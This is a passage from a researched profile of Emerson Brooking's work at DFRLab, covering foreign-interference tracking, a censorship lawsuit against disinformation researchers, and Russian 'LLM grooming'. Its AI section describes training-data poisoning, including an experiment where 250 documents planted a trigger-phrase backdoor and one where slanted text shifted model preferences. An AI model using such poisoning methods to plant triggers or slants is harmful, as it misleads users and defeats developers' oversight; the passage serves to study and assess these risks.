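Brooking oversaw the 2024 edition, which three researchers built. DFRLab (2024) kept the 18 statements but dropped the engagement measure, because that measure depended on a tool Meta had shut down. It used Ben Nimmo's Breakout Scale instead, which runs from one, for material that stays within a single community on one platform, to six, for material that provokes a policy response or includes a call for violence. The edition opened with more than 40 cases, almost half of them from US government announcements or actions.

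The tracker deliberately excluded Americans who misled other Americans. After the 2020 vote, Brookie and Kann (2020) judged in *Here's what foreign interference in the 2020 election actually looked like* that domestic disinformation had been the greater threat. Research on domestic disinformation drew the lab into a much more bitter dispute.

### What governments owe, and the charge of censorship

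Brooking set out his view of governments' duties early in his time at the lab. In March 2019 a white nationalist murdered 51 worshippers at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Two months later 18 governments and eight technology companies signed the Christchurch Call, a nonbinding pledge against terrorist and violent extremist content online. The companies agreed to remove such material proactively and to review how their algorithms contribute to radicalization. The governments promised to fund media literacy and counter-extremism campaigns and to build working relations between the companies and law enforcement.

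The Trump administration refused to sign the Christchurch Call, citing constitutional concerns. In a DFRLab article, *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership* (2019), Brooking rejected this reason because the text required no government speech code and committed signatories to respect fundamental freedoms. He added that the same administration had joined a nearly identical G7 pledge in 2017. The only apparent difference, he wrote, was that the terrorists had then been from the Islamic State and were now white nationalists. In his view, then, governments owe it to the public to work consistently with technology companies against terrorism of every ideology.

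His charge of inconsistency was fair, but he gave too little attention to the constitutional problem. American law protects much extremist speech, and officials who urge a company to delete it can pressure the company even without a formal code. His later work on Gaza showed how much legitimate speech companies remove when they try to act quickly. The United States joined the Call in 2021, under President Biden.

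Critics of disinformation research object to this kind of cooperation. In 2020 the DFRLab formed the Election Integrity Partnership with the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington and the analysis firm Graphika, according to the Atlantic Council. Their analysts logged viral rumors about voting and sometimes reported posts to the platforms. In May 2023 America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued the researchers on behalf of Jim Hoft, who runs the website *The Gateway Pundit*, and Jill Hines, a "health freedom" activist in Louisiana.

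*VICTORY*, an America First Legal press release about an early ruling, alleged a "mass-surveillance and censorship program" in which the researchers conspired with the federal government against conservative speech on elections and COVID-19. "Private entities cannot be permitted to partner with the government to censor Americans' speech," said the group's lawyer Nicholas Barry. The principle has force, since a government could otherwise evade the First Amendment by having a university make its requests. The court later noted that the researchers had recommended that platforms remove some of *The Gateway Pundit*'s posts.

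The researchers replied that they were private citizens who told companies about possible breaches of the companies' own rules. Renée DiResta, a defendant who had helped lead the project at Stanford, wrote in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026) that the platforms took no action on about two-thirds of the reports and mostly added labels when they did act.

Judge Terry Doughty dismissed the suit on 1 July 2026, although he had ruled in a related case in 2023 that federal officials had probably pressured platforms into censorship. The Supreme Court threw out that earlier ruling but did not declare the researchers' work protected speech, Scientific American reported. In the suit Doughty dismissed, the plaintiffs had obtained documents from the researchers. Hines's content appeared in only one case file, which an analyst had marked as out of scope. Nineteen files involved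 *The Gateway Pundit*, and the platforms' responses to them varied. Doughty found no evidence that the researchers had coerced or significantly encouraged Facebook to act against Hines, according to extracts in Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026).

He therefore held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they could not trace their injuries to the defendants. Techdirt reported that he first barred them from refiling, then changed the order to allow it without explanation. Only Hines appealed. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 24 November, according to *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026). The courts rejected the claims for lack of evidence and did not decide the general question of how closely researchers may work with officials.

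The DFRLab was a defendant, but neither side listed Brooking as one, and no public source connects him with the reports that the partnership sent to platforms. The tracker he directed was a separate project that rated public accusations.

The suit failed but had lasting effects. Stanford spent millions on its legal defense and closed its observatory in 2024, and DiResta lost her job. The partnership did not operate in that year's election. The State Department has since released its own files as proof of a censorship scheme, a claim DiResta (2026) disputes in *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation*. A federal judge in Washington has temporarily blocked a department policy, finding that it probably singled out people unlawfully for their views and their work on content moderation, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*.

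## Propaganda in AI training data, and his wider views on AI

In *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026* (Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, 2026), Brooking predicted that "AI poisoning", or placing material online so that AI models learn or repeat it, would become a mainstream issue that year. He was writing about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them on huge amounts of text to predict and produce text.

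His main example was the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda. It launched in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. In 2024 it published more than 3.6 million articles, which its operators copied from Russian state media and friendly influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in early 2025 that this material was probably entering LLM training data. It calls the practice "LLM grooming".

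Brooking thinks that most Pravda articles will never have a human reader and are meant for web crawlers, the programs that collect text for AI developers. The evidence of this intent is indirect. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not what the Pravda network's operators want.

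Brooking expected trouble in 2026 in particular for two reasons. He estimated that training data lagged by roughly two years, so propaganda from 2024 was only about to show up in models. He also argued that nobody can reliably audit what a deployed model has learned, so researchers like him, who had spent a decade exposing visible disinformation, could not see it there.

The second reason depends on the difference between training data and retrieval. Training data is the text a model learned from, and it shapes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Retrieval means looking up web pages while answering a question. A company can immediately block a propaganda site it finds among the pages its chatbot looks up, but it cannot delete a site from the weights, because the effect of any one page is spread across them. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*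 (2026), the only fix is to retrain the whole model, at great expense.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline* came out in April 2026. Brooking is its only named contributor, although an image of one model test credits a colleague, Esteban Ponce de León. The researchers first searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that releases a new crawl of about 2 billion items every month. Many developers, especially outside the leading AI companies, train models on it.

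The researchers then tested what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, had memorized. A base model continues the text it is given, without the further training that would make it act as an assistant. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest.

Besides Pravda, they looked for material from the Russian state outlet RT, from a long-running Russian influence operation called Doppelgänger, and from Glassbridge, Google's name for a network of Chinese public relations firms that pass off state media as independent news.

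| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | 37 pages by November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | Too recent for a proper test |
| RT article of January 2023 with a false story about biolabs in Ukraine | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's "Reliable Russian News" | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing |
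| Glassbridge news pages | Present, but without article text in those checked | Nothing |
| Chinese state television press release, circulated through Glassbridge | Present | Almost word for word |

Meta's training data for this model ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles. The study therefore does not show that any model contains Pravda text. The researchers acknowledge this, but their claim that LLM training data "has already been compromised" goes beyond their findings. Pages in Common Crawl are available for training, but developers remove duplicates and low-quality text first.

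The RT result is real evidence that a model can store a propaganda article. It doesn't show that a chatbot would repeat the biolabs story when somebody asked about it, because the researchers had supplied the first sentence, and a model can complete a text that it would describe as false if questioned. RT also publishes openly for human readers, so its article is not a clear case of AI poisoning. The Doppelgänger result is a warning against counting archived pages, since nearly 10,000 of them left nothing that the researchers could recover. (A model may still pick up a slant from text that it cannot recite.)

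The DFRLab expects the 40,000 Pravda pages to "almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The pages make up at most 0.002% of a single crawl of 2 billion items, but their share could be much higher on a subject that few other sites cover.

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a widely used training collection for text that matched Chinese state-coordinated media. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, but in as many as 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The DFRLab published no similar breakdown by topic for Pravda, so the lab's prediction is hard to assess.

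### How much text it takes to change a model

Brooking's forecast and the DFRLab study both cite an October 2025 experiment as proof that a tiny amount of bad text is enough to corrupt a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, reported it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared.

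The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The result surprised researchers, who had assumed that a model trained on twenty times as much clean text would need far more poisoned documents.

Brooking took the result to mean that trace amounts of faulty data can "poison" even very large models. The DFRLab wrote that 250 documents could compromise the answers of "very large" models of 13 billion parameters. Neither description fits well, because Llama 3.1 405B is about thirty times as large as those models, and the poisoned models wrote normally unless the trigger phrase appeared. Nobody tested whether they had absorbed a false claim or a political slant. Anthropic itself cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more complex behavior.

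Another reason to doubt that the number applies to propaganda is that an invented trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training text, so nothing contradicts the poisoned documents. A false story about Ukraine, by contrast, would appear alongside a great deal of accurate reporting that contradicts it.

A later experiment comes closer to Brooking's subject. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that included passages favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these passages made up 0.001% of the training text, the base models preferred the favored company 3 to 11 percentage points more often than models trained without them. After instruction training, which turns a base model into an assistant, the shift fell to about 2 points at the two largest model sizes.

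A slant in training data can survive into a finished assistant, though only a weak one did here. The amount of slanted text was similar to Pravda's share of a crawl, but all of it pushed a single preference, while the Pravda sites cover many subjects. Ordinary later training removed most of the effect, which counts against the DFRLab's claim that only a full retrain can help. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

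The best evidence for Brooking's general worry comes from the China research. Waight and colleagues further trained a 13-billion-parameter Meta model on Chinese state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. This exposure was more concentrated than in an ordinary training set, where such documents are scattered.

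They also tested commercial chatbots. Human raters who did not know which answer was which found the Chinese-language answers about China's leaders and institutions more favorable than the English ones in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is a correlation, and a language can differ from English in other ways, but it fits the DFRLab's expectation that languages with less text online are more exposed. China's state media, however, wrote mainly for human audiences, which suggests that a government with a controlled press may influence AI models without anything like the Pravda network.

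The DFRLab proposes auditing archives such as Common Crawl and removing known propaganda before training. Its researchers worry most about smaller developers and those who make open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they rely more on public archives and filter less. At least one developer has acted on the same concern. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, describes removing sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and screening Russian-language text by topic. The developers knew of no earlier model with such a filter. Blocking sites by name takes little effort and is worth doing, but it doesn't remove other copies of the articles that the Pravda sites republish.

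### What chatbots repeat

The most widely quoted number about the Pravda network comes from NewsGuard. According to Axios, NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's claims in a third of their answers. NewsGuard presented this as a sign that the flood of articles was working.

*LLMs grooming or data voids*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, offers a different explanation. On 22 April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. They repeated each question from Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the site to support the false claim.

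Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had run into "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources are scarce, and had used whatever they found. They also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

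The 33% and 5% figures come from different questions and scoring methods, so they are not directly comparable. The Harvard study discloses more about its method, but it was small, used only English, and could not fully rule out that chatbots had made up some claims. A data void also does not rule out manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps, whether or not its operators look for them, and the researchers accept that someone can create a void on purpose. Still, their finding suggests that a user who asks an ordinary question about the war is unlikely to get an answer based on Pravda content.

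Newer tests suggest the same. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and left falsehoods unchallenged less often than traditional search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both. NewsGuard's *Reports* gives a failure rate of more than 28% for 11 AI tools in January 2026, but that audit covered controversial news in general, so it cannot show whether the Pravda problem has grown or shrunk.

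The clearest failure of 2026 came in the midterm campaign. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the invented Zelenskyy stories. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation. A week later, MPR News published an Associated Press report, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), about videos that misused real people's names and photographs against two Democratic Senate candidates.

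The day-old video could not have been in the chatbots' training data, so the failure was in retrieval. There was also a data void, because no authoritative rebuttal existed yet. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis and once directed the US intelligence center on foreign influence, thought it was unclear whether Storm-1516 had targeted the chatbots.

Brooking correctly predicted that the issue would attract wider attention in 2026. His prediction about training data has less support, because researchers have not yet traced a chatbot's false answer to Pravda pages in its training text. The most important incident of the election year was of a kind he considers easier to fix.

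### Forecasting, computing power and human judgment

Brooking gave his broader views on AI in interviews that the Atlantic Council published with its 2026 Global Foresight report. Asked how well AI predicts the future, he said that prediction was not a strength of current systems and that any policymaker would be "very poorly served" by opening an LLM and asking what will happen next.

That judgment was soon out of date. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. On a scale where zero means a tie, the AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant, though individual professionals still took the top four places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*,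 de Neufville (2026) thinks LLMs are now close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, a year after he argued that they could not compete.

Brooking's advice still applies, but more narrowly. The leading programs are mostly specialized systems, and tournaments use precise questions whose answers can be checked later. A policymaker who asks a chatbot what comes next is asking a vaguer question. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general chatbots only about six months behind the specialized systems. He considers it an open problem how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the risk of a stock market crash. Policymakers often need answers to questions of this kind.

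Brooking's second prediction was that AI growth would soon reach "something that feels like a ceiling". He told the Atlantic Council that AI capability had increased exponentially because companies devoted exponentially more computing power and energy to it, and that this could not continue forever.

AI capabilities showed no sign of levelling off by December 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the two years before. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for the testing organization METR that the abilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

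Figures from the AI companies are consistent with this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Lower loss is better, and it had fallen at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The measure excludes any gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Brooking gave no date for his ceiling, so it may still come later.

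He suggested watching the context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. He said it had grown from about 4,000 characters at ChatGPT's launch to as much as 2 million, though these figures appear to be counts of tokens, the short pieces of words that developers count. He thought further exponential growth might put AI on a path to general intelligence. Epoch AI associates the recent acceleration in AI progress with reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which suggests the context window is not the only sign to watch. He also suggested watching money, because a limit on the valuations of AI companies could send shocks through the whole field.

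Brooking also worried that very capable AI assistants would cost so much and use so much energy that only a few people might have them. His concern is about the next ten years, so one year can't settle it, but forecasting offers a small counterexample so far. Alexander notes that a team of top human forecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, while ordinary chatbots are now approaching the same standard.

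Brooking's strongest warning was that AI might never predict the future very well but would feel good enough for people to hand it the task, along with much of their critical thinking. He called this a tragedy "no matter how capable AI becomes". He also thought that the models, because they learn from what people have already written, could keep narrowing what people believe is possible. The forecasting results weaken his argument about prediction, since relying on a good forecaster is often sensible, but they don't address his concern about what people lose when they stop practicing a skill.

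Brooking's writing on AI poisoning reflects the same concern. If deceptive sources have altered a model's knowledge, he wrote in January, "then the users' will be, too". That assumes people accept a chatbot's answers without checking them. The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram is a reason for caution, because cutting users' exposure to misinformation did not measurably change their beliefs. However, a chatbot's direct answer may well be more persuasive than a post in a feed.

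All of these concerns involve what people do with AI, either as propagandists or as users who depend on it too much. No public statement by Brooking has turned up on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or the risk that AI could cause human extinction.
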